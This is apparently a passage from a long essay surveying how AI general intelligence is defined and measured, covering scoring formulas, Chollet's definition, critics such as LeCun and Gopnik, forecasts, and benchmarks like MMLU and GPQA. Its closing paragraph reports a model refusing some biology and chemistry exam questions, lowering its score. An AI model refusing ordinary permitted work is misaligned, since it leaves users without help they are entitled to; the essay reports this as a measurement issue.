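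By this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. (Fourati starts from an arithmetic mean of 58% for GPT-5, one point higher than the total above.) But the 24% depends heavily on how the formula treats GPT-5's zero for memory storage. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, and the harmonic mean can't be calculated because that would require dividing by zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with 10^−6. Replacing the zero with 1% instead raises GPT-5's score to about 36%, even though a model that scores 1% for memory is hardly more useful than one that scores zero.

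Fourati calls even 24% an upper bound, because several domain scores also fall sharply under a geometric mean of their parts. Visual processing, for example, falls from 40% to about 1%. Much of that drop comes from the pass marks, since GPT-5's 70.8% on SPACE earns no credit. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because the percentage of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard their designers made them. The same formula gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro 67% on 17 ordinary benchmarks, none of which tests memory from one session to the next.

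The geometric mean may also give too much weight to one missing ability. Some people can no longer form new memories after a brain injury but still converse and reason well. Most of us would call them intelligent, yet the geometric mean of their abilities would be close to zero. Fourati could answer that these people need help to get through a week, while a well-educated adult doesn't. Both points seem right to me, but they describe different things, intelligence and the ability to manage without help, which suggests a narrower use for the formula.

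The score indicates how well a model might do on work that needs all the abilities together, such as a project lasting several weeks, but a model with a low score could still match an expert on a problem that can be solved in one sitting.

### Google DeepMind's two frameworks

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes partial progress by rating how well a system performs separately from how general it is. An Emerging system, the lowest performance level it describes, is about as good as an unskilled person. Competent, Expert and Virtuoso systems reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the Go program AlphaGo is Virtuoso but narrow on this scheme, while the chatbots of about 2024 are general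 but only Emerging.

A general system counts as Competent when it matches the median skilled adult on most tasks, so it could qualify even if it failed completely at a few. To apply this rule, researchers would need an agreed list of tasks to define "most". They would also need to recruit skilled people to provide scores for each task, such as translators for translation and lawyers for contracts. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel also criticize the scheme for treating every system as either narrow or general. They propose five degrees of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

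In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. They add two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. They don't include speed as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. If Hendrycks and colleagues had also left out speed, GPT-5 would have scored 54 out of 90, or 60%.

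Their procedure has three steps. Researchers first give the system a broad set of private tasks for each faculty, and an independent party checks the tasks and results. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the procedure with three invented systems and score no real model. Good tests are scarce for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, so *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for designing them.

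Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the human sample. This understates how unusual such a profile is. If the faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, about one in eleven would be. They also say that a system that lags behind people on even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. If "lagging" means scoring below the median, most people don't match it either. The claim is much more plausible for a score far below the normal human range, such as GPT-5's zero for memory storage.

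Burnell and colleagues would test a whole system, including its built-in tools, and judge how well it keeps track of information, regardless of method. An assistant that rereads its notes might therefore do well on memory in their tests and get zero from Hendrycks and colleagues. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that a system that looks up a historical date shows that it can search, not that it remembers. At a minimum, they want the people in the comparison group to have the same tools.

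### Whether tests made for people work on models

In *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Reddy (2025) argues against the assumption behind all these comparisons, that human abilities are a sensible standard for a machine. Reddy gave leading models CHC-style questions and marked each answer twice, once accepting only an exact match with the expected answer and once having a language model judge whether the answer contained the right idea. Across 1,800 answers, the two sets of marks had a correlation of only 0.175. Reddy concludes that applying human tests to language models is a category error.

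A simpler explanation for the results is that the marking was bad. Exact matching fails a model that writes "The capital of France is Paris" when the expected answer is "Paris", though any sensible human marker would accept the longer answer. The results for acquired knowledge are stranger, because every model got 100% by exact matching but only between 25% and 62% from the judge. The judge should also accept an answer that exactly matches the correct one, so a fault in the answer key or the software is much more likely than a real finding about the models. Reddy also contradicts the 100% scores by writing in the abstract that exact-match accuracy on knowledge tasks was close to zero. Reddy calculates that eight models would all get perfect scores on 50 questions by chance only once in 10^120 attempts, but this treats each answer as a coin toss, which is wrong for a model that has learned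 the answers.

Reddy claims, as a theorem, that any general factor in language models has nothing in common with the human factor and is a function of correlations in the training data, constraints of the architecture, sensitivity to prompts, and artifacts of splitting text into tokens. Reddy doesn't derive this from premises, say what the function is or measure the four contributions, so the theorem is only an assertion. It isn't obviously true, either, because Reddy lists shared neural resources among the causes of the human factor, and the constraints of a model's architecture could be their counterpart.

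There is better evidence for a more modest version of the objection, that a test can measure different abilities in models than in people. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models score 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices when they get the puzzles as text descriptions instead of images. Most people see the shapes easily, so the picture version tests their reasoning, but for these models it is partly a test of vision. Memory tests can have the same problem. A person who has to repeat twelve digits must hold them in mind, but a model still has the digits in its input.

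Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this. Although people's scores on reasoning tests predict their scores on many other tests, the researchers say this may not hold for AI, so they give reasoning the same weight as every other domain. Their tests can still show how closely a model's performance resembles a person's, even if the causes differ. Reddy compares such testing to assessing a radar system's vision with an optician's chart. But a chart of letters is a fair test for a camera that has to read license plates from across a parking lot, even though the camera has no retina.

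An eye chart is less informative about a camera than about a driver. A driver who reads the bottom line can probably also spot a child stepping off the curb, because people use the same eyesight for both. Software that reads letters perfectly may not recognize a child at all. Similarly, a model's high score on a human test is good evidence about that task and very similar ones, but researchers who want to know about a different ability have to test it directly.

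## The view that skill on tests is not intelligence

On the third view, how a model acquired its skills matters more than its test scores, which may mostly reflect how much training the developers did. A researcher could test every ability directly, get high scores, and still not know how the model acquired its skills. Someone who has memorized 5,000 Hungarian sentences will do as well as a fluent speaker on a test made of those sentences, but won't understand a phone call about a burst pipe. In this section, "general intelligence" mostly means efficiency at learning new tasks, because that would let a model handle tasks the tests left out.

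### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, gave this view its most exact form in 2019. His full formula includes weights for how much each task matters and how likely each course of training is. Without them, it is roughly:

I = average over tasks of [S × G / (P + E)]

- S is the level of skill that the system reaches on a task.
- G is the generalization difficulty, the share of a working solution that the training examples don't supply. It is near 0 if a rule that fits the examples also solves the test, and near 1 if the test requires something very different.
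- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system already contained before it started to practice.
- E stands for experience, the relevant new information that the system received during practice, on the same scale.

Suppose two systems learn to read an old form of shorthand. Developers train system A on pages that contain nearly every sign in the test, and it reads 95% of the test correctly. System B gets a short primer, works out most of the other signs from how the first ones are built, and reads 80%. With invented but plausible values, the calculation looks like this:

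| System | S | G | P | E | S × G / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.20 |

System A is more skilled and is the better choice for reading old letters. But on this task, system B is about eleven times as intelligent by Chollet's measure. A complete calculation would also average over other ways of training each system, since A might have managed with the primer if anyone had tried it. So when a system has been heavily trained, we can't tell from its score how fast it learns, and it isn't necessarily slow.

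The formula adds priors and experience together, so developers can't improve the result by building knowledge in instead of teaching it. It counts only information relevant to the task. For example, having read cookbooks doesn't lower a model's result on finding its way through a maze.

Nobody can calculate this score for a real system, because Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a given result, and no general procedure can find that program. In practice, the definition is a guide to designing tests. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the ARC-AGI tests, uses puzzles that require very little prior knowledge to make it harder for developers to "buy" skill.

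The definition may also be too narrow. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. The psychological theory that Hendrycks and colleagues used gives a similar reason for doubt, because it counts acquired knowledge as a broad ability. A doctor who recognizes a rare disease from two symptoms is using what she knows, and most of us would call that intelligent without asking how long she took to learn it.

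### Uneven skills and piecemeal training

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, writes in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026) that models do extremely well on some problems and fail surprisingly on similar ones. A teacher who sees a student solve a hard algebra problem can usually assume that the student can do the easy ones too. Mitchell says this inference doesn't work for models, which may answer a question correctly in one wording and fail when somebody rephrases it.

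Mitchell also points out that a system can get the right answers for the wrong reasons. Her example is a neural network, described in a 2018 paper, that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. The network was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because rulers often appeared in the training photographs of malignant lesions. To expose the problem, a researcher would have to photograph the same lesion with and without a ruler, since testing the network on more photographs of the same kind would not reveal it. Mitchell notes that psychologists who study babies and animals spend years learning to design such controls, and that AI researchers have not generally adopted them.

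Some of her evidence is weaker than the argument. The lesion classifier was not a language model, and the Apple study she cites, in which irrelevant details lowered scores on school mathematics problems, tested models that developers have since replaced. Whether a profile looks jagged also depends on whose idea of difficulty we use. People would look jagged too if we ranked tasks by how hard they are for a computer, since most of us can follow the plot of a film but can't multiply two six-digit numbers in our heads.

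If a model's success on one task is only weak evidence that it will succeed on a similar one, a hospital or a law firm can predict less from a model's good benchmark score than from the same score by a person. Desai and colleagues' finding that different benchmarks rank models similarly doesn't remove this problem, because one model can beat another on every test while both fail at things their users would expect to be easy.

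Part of the unevenness may come from how laboratories add abilities to a model. Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, writes in a letter titled *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that developers got the first broad gains by training on the public web and have now used nearly all of its open text. To make a model do well in a niche of finance or in a particular programming language, they may have to find or generate data on that subject, remove bad text and duplicates, and paraphrase the rest. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments in which it repeatedly practices a narrow set of tasks.

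In Chollet's terms, all this work adds to experience (E). Ng observes that a typical person has seen vastly less text and practiced far less, yet can generalize to a much wider range of tasks. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because counting words leaves out the years a person has spent looking at things, handling them and talking to people. Ng's claim that progress is piecemeal is easier to check. It would be wrong if practice with one set of programs made a model about equally good at programs it had never practiced with.

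Ng nevertheless calls the models a more general form of intelligence than earlier technology, and he expects piecemeal work to keep producing rapid progress. He rejects the claims that the models will lead to AGI within a few years and that they are only good for demonstrations.

### Whether text can teach a model how the world works

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that no amount of such training will be enough. The Yale Review quotes a 2022 essay in which he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. (He speaks of "human-level" intelligence because he denies that general intelligence exists.)

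LeCun made the same argument at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, as Kahn reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026). He said that language models had succeeded because "language is easy". They can pass the bar exam and write code, but nobody has a domestic robot or a car that can drive itself everywhere. He thinks they lack a world model that connects cause and effect and predicts what an action will do before they take it. People use such predictions to plan. For example, a waiter carrying a full tray through a swinging door expects the door to come back and turns his shoulder to stop it. Books that mention swinging doors rarely record physical details such as the force involved.

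LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is trying to build systems that learn world models from video and predict what will happen to objects instead of filling in every pixel of the next frame. The company's prospects depend partly on his being right about language models, so he has a financial interest in the debate, as Huang did when he announced AGI.

Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, gave the opposing argument in 2023. He said a network has to learn about the world, including people's hopes and motivations, to predict text accurately. He has since said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", so he evidently thinks a system can have a world model and still generalize badly.

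Some evidence now counts against LeCun's claim in its broadest form. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and used them to plan. In one maze with guards and moving patrols, where it could also run its own code, it wrote one program to model the patrols and another to check its predictions against what happened. The model was therefore predicting the consequences of actions, but in turn-based games where the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. The result is much weaker evidence about spilled drinks and swinging doors, which are LeCun's main concern.

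Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, also said at Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI. He said they needed to learn continuously and from a few examples, to have long-term memory, and to reason and plan better. He thinks one or two more breakthroughs might be enough, whereas LeCun wants a completely different approach. Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away and gave it a 50% chance within the decade, though not from models built exactly like today's. His view is closer to that of Hendrycks and colleagues than to LeCun's.

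Hassabis also sets a higher standard than most, one that no individual person meets. He says that a machine must have all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, including those of the greatest scientists and artists, and must come up with important conjectures as well as prove them.

### Marcus on GPT-6 Astra

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written the day Astra was released, the well-known skeptic Gary Marcus called it impressive and, judging by several reports, a genuine advance. He also called it "extraordinarily" vindicating, because Astra created and used symbolic world models, which he had recommended for nearly a decade.

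A symbolic model represents things with explicit symbols and rules, as algebra does. While playing, Astra wrote itself notes such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which meant lengthening one mechanism and then shortening another. Another note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, what the player was carrying and which way it faced. Marcus has long argued that neural networks need symbolic models to reason reliably. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue that making networks larger is not enough, and favor systems that combine pattern recognition with symbolic reasoning.

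How far Astra supports Marcus's view depends on where its symbols came from. If OpenAI built a separate symbolic component into Astra, Marcus was right about what was missing. If a neural network learned to write symbolic notes through ordinary training, he was right that symbols help but wrong if he thought developers had to build them in. Marcus complains that the public knows little about how Astra works, which also makes his own claim hard to judge. Nine months earlier, in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, he had still listed the lack of world models among the faults of language models.

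He described his reaction as very tentative and said the key question was how robust Astra's new ability was. He suspected that Astra would do best where a computer can check the answer and would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He did not accept its success on ARC-AGI as proof of AGI.

### Predictions and moving goalposts

Critics often accuse skeptics of moving the goalposts by saying, whenever a model passes a test, that the test never measured intelligence. The skeptics' view would have a serious fault if nothing could count against it. No test result will refute their general claim that skill differs from intelligence, because that claim is conceptual. But those who argue that language models learn new tasks inefficiently are making a factual claim, and they have made predictions about it.

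Some of those predictions have failed. Chollet said that a leading model would probably saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year. Astra did so in about six months, and in a post quoted in *GPT-6 Astra*, a Hacker News discussion, he wrote that progress had been twice as fast as he expected. ARC Prize had also expected models to need many more actions than people to solve a new game, but it reported that Astra did not, at least when the harness preserved the model's reasoning between moves. In these small games, a language model now learns efficiently by the standard that the view's supporters chose, which counts against the view.

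Chollet also claims, in the abstract for his 2025 conference talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Astra's success doesn't refute this claim, because it may come from later stages of training. The claim is harder to test, because researchers would have to compare models that differ only in their pretraining.

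The charge of moving the goalposts has some merit for the first ARC test. In 2019, Chollet presented it as a way to measure humanlike fluid intelligence (the ability to solve new problems with little prior knowledge) and to compare machines fairly with people. After models had done well on it, he wrote that passing showed "non-zero fluid intelligence" but revealed rather little about how close a system was to human intelligence (quoted in Willison, 2025). That is a much weaker interpretation of passing, although the 2019 paper did call the test a work in progress. He also changed his mind about the models. When OpenAI's o3 did well on the test in December 2024, he wrote that it could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not, as Willison (2024) records.

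ARC Prize was not making excuses when it said in September that a saturated score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, because it had said the same at the launch. Passing a test can be necessary without being sufficient. Pilots must pass an eye exam, for example, but passing it doesn't show that they can fly a plane.

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated December 2024, Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage made a public bet about ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, mastering the basics of almost any new video game within hours, and writing a Pulitzer-caliber book. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. A panel of judges will decide, and developers may tailor a system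 to each task at modest cost.

The bet would be more informative if Marcus lost, because both men agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. But four of the ten tasks are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do, and a system needs at least two of those to reach eight. Marcus could therefore win against a system that did everything on the list expected of ordinary adults, lawyers and programmers. When Astra came out, he said that as far as he knew no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten. In December 2026 he predicted that nobody would reach AGI in 2027, because current systems lack reliability and deep understanding, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*.

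LeCun's "never" has no deadline, and it is unclear which models it covers. Developers already train their models on images and on problems with checkable answers as well as text. If one of these models reaches human level, LeCun could say that it is no longer a language model. To make his prediction testable, he would have to say which additions are allowed.

People on the other side have the same problem. Brockman and Huang announced AGI without naming a test, as the AGI Society pointed out, so no result could prove them wrong. Other enthusiasts have made more specific predictions, some of which have failed. Mitchell recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Ten years later, she writes, there is a shortage of radiologists. Kahn reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's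 chief executive, predicted at Davos that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year, meaning by January 2027.

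## The view that general intelligence is the wrong concept

Both sides of the debate over whether language models have general intelligence assume that such a quality exists. Some researchers doubt that it does, though their reasons differ considerably.

### Whether people have it

LeCun objects to the concept of general intelligence as well as to language models. On the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* in late 2025, he said "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He thinks people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, saying that people are terrible at it compared with machines because good play requires searching a huge tree of possible moves and we don't have enough memory.

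Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialize to some degree in whatever it is learning. But he said a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also said human brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines (idealized computers that can carry out any step-by-step calculation). He found it amazing that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess at all.

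Hassabis is right that a general learner doesn't have to be good at everything. Someone who learns chess and then loses to a computer has still learned chess. LeCun needs an example of something people can't learn, and such examples exist. Suppose someone scrambles the pixels of every photograph in the same way, so that each picture looks like static. A simple neural network that ignores which pixels are next to each other can learn to tell dogs from cats in the scrambled pictures as well as in the originals. People almost certainly couldn't learn this by looking, because human vision relies on neighboring points belonging together.

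Hassabis could correctly answer that a person with enough paper could do the network's arithmetic by hand, but this makes the standard too easy to meet. A program that tries every possible rule in turn will also eventually find one that fits the examples. If the rule takes 100 bits to write down, about as much as a dozen characters of text, there are about 10^30 candidates, and checking a billion per second would take 40 trillion years. Nobody would call that program intelligent, so general intelligence can't just be the ability to learn anything in principle.

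His concession about specialization is more useful. He accepts the no-free-lunch theorem, which says that no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. But nobody faces all possible problems, and one system can learn to solve more of the problems that come up in practice than another can. Generality in this sense is a matter of degree, so we can use it to compare a person, a cat and a language model.

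LeCun rejects the term "general intelligence" but seems to need much of the idea himself. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he suggested in 2026 that current models aren't intelligent because real intelligence appears when you solve new problems without prior training. That ability isn't limited to one kind of problem.

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist and philosopher at Berkeley, has another reason for denying that people have a single general intelligence. In Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, recorded in October 2025, she says that children have several cognitive capacities, some of which conflict. Her two-year-old son, given a spoon and an avocado, banged the avocado, turned it over and tried many other things without getting any of it into his mouth. Exploring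 like this means trying unlikely ideas and changing your mind on little evidence. Schools and IQ tests mostly reward the opposite, using what you already know to reach a set goal.

This is a good reason not to rank all minds on one scale, but it is weaker evidence against a general ability to learn, because the same learner can explore widely at first and narrow its search later. Gopnik herself describes simulated annealing, a search method from computer science that starts with large jumps and gradually moves to small adjustments.

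### Models as cultural technologies

Gopnik also thinks it is a mistake to see language models as intelligent agents. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues compare them to writing, print, libraries and markets. A cultural technology changes how people pass on what they know. A social technology, such as a market, condenses what many people know so that they can coordinate. A copper buyer, for example, can go by the price without knowing what is happening at every mine. Models condense an enormous body of text and let people rework it, so someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

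Farrell and colleagues contrast this with people and animals, who act on a changing world, revise their models of it and come up with new goals. They say that more data and computing power won't turn language models into agents of this kind. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, one of the four, says in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) that worrying about models growing into uncontrollable AGI makes about as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogs going feral. He thinks that models offer intellect, which the historian Jacques Barzun distinguished from intelligence. Intelligence belongs to an individual, while intellect is intelligence that people have stored in a form others can use. For example, inventing the alphabet took intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it have learned it.

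The literary scholar Ted Underwood describes this view as a somewhat more positive response to the models than calling them parrots. It doesn't imply that they are unimportant. Gopnik points out that print changed the world a great deal, while a kitten probably won't, even though it is an intelligent agent.

Models learn to reproduce their training text well on average, so Farrell and colleagues expect them to be least accurate in situations that were rare in that text or are entirely new. Farrell, a political scientist, develops the idea in *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung* by comparing models to the tradition behind the epic singers of 1930s Yugoslavia, who composed long songs from stock phrases and scenes. He suspects that models do well at programming and mathematics olympiads because both similarly involve fitting a known formula to a particular problem. He expects models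 to produce surprising combinations but to have limited originality. The *Science* article also says that models might find patterns across human knowledge that no individual could see, so the account allows for at least those discoveries that come from combining existing ideas.

Models have since proved open conjectures. The economist Tyler Cowen had already raised a similar objection with Gopnik in 2025, saying that reasoning models could prove theorems. She answered that models find statistical patterns in the steps people took to solve earlier problems and reproduce them on new ones. She said she would be impressed if models designed experiments that revealed something new about the world. Cowen replied that they already did this in biology. Gopnik compared the models' reasoning to a child applying a multiplication formula, and later said that we would see what happens.

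Her co-authors have kept their position. In *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026), Shalizi calls generative AI "mechanized/prosthetic tradition". In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he and Farrell still call it a category error to see models as self-motivated agents in the making. The mathematician Terence Tao's explanation of AI's success in mathematics fits their account, though he wasn't defending it. In the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), he says AI uses the field's "very mature theories and textbooks".

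A result from 2026 is harder to reconcile with this view. According to *Nature*, Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve a puzzle collected by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and the solution used a strategy that surprised specialists. Farrell predicted surprise, but "limited originality" describes this proof only if a proof built from known methods can't be very original. By that standard, most human proofs aren't very original either. Shalizi accepts that much of human culture is formulaic, but then we can't distinguish models from mathematicians by their proofs.

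The prediction also depends on an assumption about how models learn. If most web pages made the same mistake about a probability puzzle, a model that only matched its training text would repeat it. But developers also train reasoning models to reach correct answers, which makes them less likely to repeat common mistakes. Shalizi acknowledges in a footnote that developers can aim for a distribution different from that of the training text. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) goes further, arguing that models infer general causal relationships from text, though it treats its proposed method of inference as a plausible assumption about such neural networks.

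Gopnik compares language models to a library by asking who knows more, you or the Berkeley library. But a library can't solve a new economics problem, and Cowen says GPT-5 can usually solve ones he has just made up. Markets are a better comparison, because they can arrive at a price that no trader could have calculated, and few people would call a market intelligent. Producing new results therefore doesn't prove that a model is an intelligent agent. A cultural technology could still be one, though, and *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) describes models as both products of cultural evolution and new agents in it.

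Farrell would say that a singer has intentions and adapts the song to the audience, while a model is only the tradition that singers draw on. This returns to the dispute over whether intelligence requires goals of one's own. Chen and colleagues deny that it does. Gopnik's condition about experiments is easier to check. A model might find a proof by reworking what mathematicians have already written, but the result of a new experiment isn't in any text.

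### Keeping generality and dropping intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose that researchers stop trying to measure intelligence and measure generality instead. They find three assumptions behind intelligence tests for models:

- Generality: a system should do well across a wide range of tasks.
- Stability: a fixed set of tasks can represent ability.
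- Realism: a real underlying property, intelligence, explains performance.

They want to keep only the concept of generality. Part of their evidence is that models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles don't follow the same trend as their ratings on LMArena, which reflect users' preferences. This is limited support, because people may prefer an answer for its tone or layout, and the rankings Desai and colleagues compared support the opposite conclusion.

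Formally, the generality of a model M is its expected score over a set of tasks:

E_G(M) = E_{t~Q}[f_M(t)]

Here f_M(t) is the model's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q sets how much each task counts. A model that scores 0.9 on translation, 0.6 on programming and 0.3 on chess has a generality of 0.6 if the three count equally. Realists also claim that all these scores derive from a hidden list of numbers, I(M), which represents the model's intelligence.

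To show that generality doesn't need realism, Dhar and colleagues imagine engineers building robots to play handball, badminton and polo. An engineer who trains for all three sports succeeds. Another assumes there is an "athletic intelligence" and fails, because the sports make incompatible demands. But Dhar and colleagues stipulate these results, and they say the successful robot learns a representation that transfers across all three sports, which sounds like athletic intelligence. Their definition also sets no limit on the length of I(M), so a language model's own weights would qualify, and realism would be true of every model. A more interesting question is whether a few numbers would be enough.

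Dhar and colleagues then argue that an average isn't enough, because two models with the same average may fail on different tasks, one on easy tasks and the other on hard ones. They arrange tasks by difficulty, h, and write ψ(h) for the model's success rate at each level. Their measure of generality, Γ, depends on how widely the successes are spread around their average difficulty, h̄:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh, and Γ = 1/S

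This step fails on a simple example. Suppose model A solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, and model B solves every task up to difficulty 4.

| | Average difficulty solved (h̄) | S² | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 1/12 | 3.46 |
| Model B | 2 | 16/3 | 0.43 |

The formula makes A eight times as general as B, even though B can do everything A can and much more. Dividing S² by the total amount of success, as in an ordinary variance, still makes A four times as general. The simple average ranks B higher, so the two measures of generality give opposite rankings. Γ could still help show whether a model fails abruptly or gradually as tasks get harder, but only alongside a measure of how hard the tasks are.

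Their theorem on the benefits of testing many tasks has a similar problem. They derive an error with two parts, one that shrinks as the number of questions per task, m, grows and another that shrinks as the number of tasks, n, grows. They then replace the sum with 1/√(nm). For 25 tasks with 100 questions each, ignoring constants, the sum is 1/√100 + 1/√25 = 0.3, but the replacement gives 0.02. The larger figure makes more sense, since we learn little about a twenty-sixth task by adding questions to the same 25.

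The simple average survives these problems, but somebody still has to choose Q.

### Who decides what counts

Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, makes this objection to OpenAI's charter. She told Information Age that the phrase "economically valuable work" contains a value judgment, because economic value depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward, and that it favors productivity over care, responsibility and ethical judgment. For example, looking after a sick parent counts as economically valuable if an aide does it for wages, but not if a daughter does it for free. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asks which humans, at what, and with which tools.

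The choice of weights can change the result a lot. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on bookkeeping and 0.2 on care. If bookkeeping counts for 90% of the total, the model's average is 0.83. If the two count equally, the average is 0.55. Either average is a fact about the model once somebody has stated the weights. Inflation figures work similarly, since statisticians decide which goods to include and then measure the prices.

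*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes six traps that make it harder to set good research goals and argues that talk of AGI makes each one worse. It favours many specific scientific, engineering and social goals over AGI. For example, a laboratory that sets out to transcribe Welsh phone calls with fewer than 5% of the words wrong can tell whether it has succeeded. If the field needs one unifying goal, the paper suggests "supporting and benefiting human beings".

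That goal is at least as vague as AGI, so vagueness alone can't be a decisive objection to AGI. A stronger reason to prefer it is that it describes the purpose of the research, while AGI describes a kind of machine. But a poor goal can still be a useful description. Doctors mostly aim to treat particular illnesses, not to improve health in general, but they can still say that a patient is healthy.

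Vague concepts can also help people work together. Musser reports that AGI united a small community of researchers in the 1990s, when progress in AI had slowed and talk of building thinking machines could make you look crazy. One of them, Ben Goertzel, calls the human level "an arbitrary point", but the researchers didn't need an exact threshold to know that they wanted something broader than a chess program. Gopnik compares general intelligence to life, which scientists once expected to be a single simple thing but found to involve many processes. Biologists still use the word "life", though, and they agree that moss is alive and rocks aren't, even though they disagree about viruses.

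The term "general intelligence" is harder to apply than a vague word such as "tall" because it involves more than one scale. People who disagree about whether someone is tall can still agree on who is taller. But two people can accept all of Astra's test results and still disagree about whether it is more intelligent than a twelve-year-old, because one cares more about research mathematics and the other about learning a card game quickly.

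## What tests show about the range of models' knowledge

Anyone who argues that models have general intelligence, in the sense of breadth, needs evidence that models know a lot about many subjects. Most of that evidence comes from exams. Researchers have had to keep writing harder exams because models soon scored near the maximum on each one.

### From MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam

MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding) was the standard test for several years. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released it in 2020. It has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and guessing among the four options gets about 25%. OpenAI's GPT-3 got about 44%. By January 2025, the best models got more than 90% (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025), which few people, if any, could do across all 57 subjects.

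GPQA, a harder test that David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, has multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who had doctorates or were working toward them. Other experts in the same field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they could search the web and typically spent more than half an hour on a question. GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that the experts answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. Claude Fable 5 scored 94% on it, and Anthropic considers the test saturated, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, now lists GPQA Diamond as a legacy evaluation on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

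A score can depend on something other than knowledge, even on a saturated test. Anthropic's safeguards make Fable 5 refuse some questions about biology and chemistry. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's GPQA Diamond score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when testers counted refusals as failures. The lower figure is useful to a chemist deciding whether to pay for the product, but it is a poor measure of how much chemistry the model knows.

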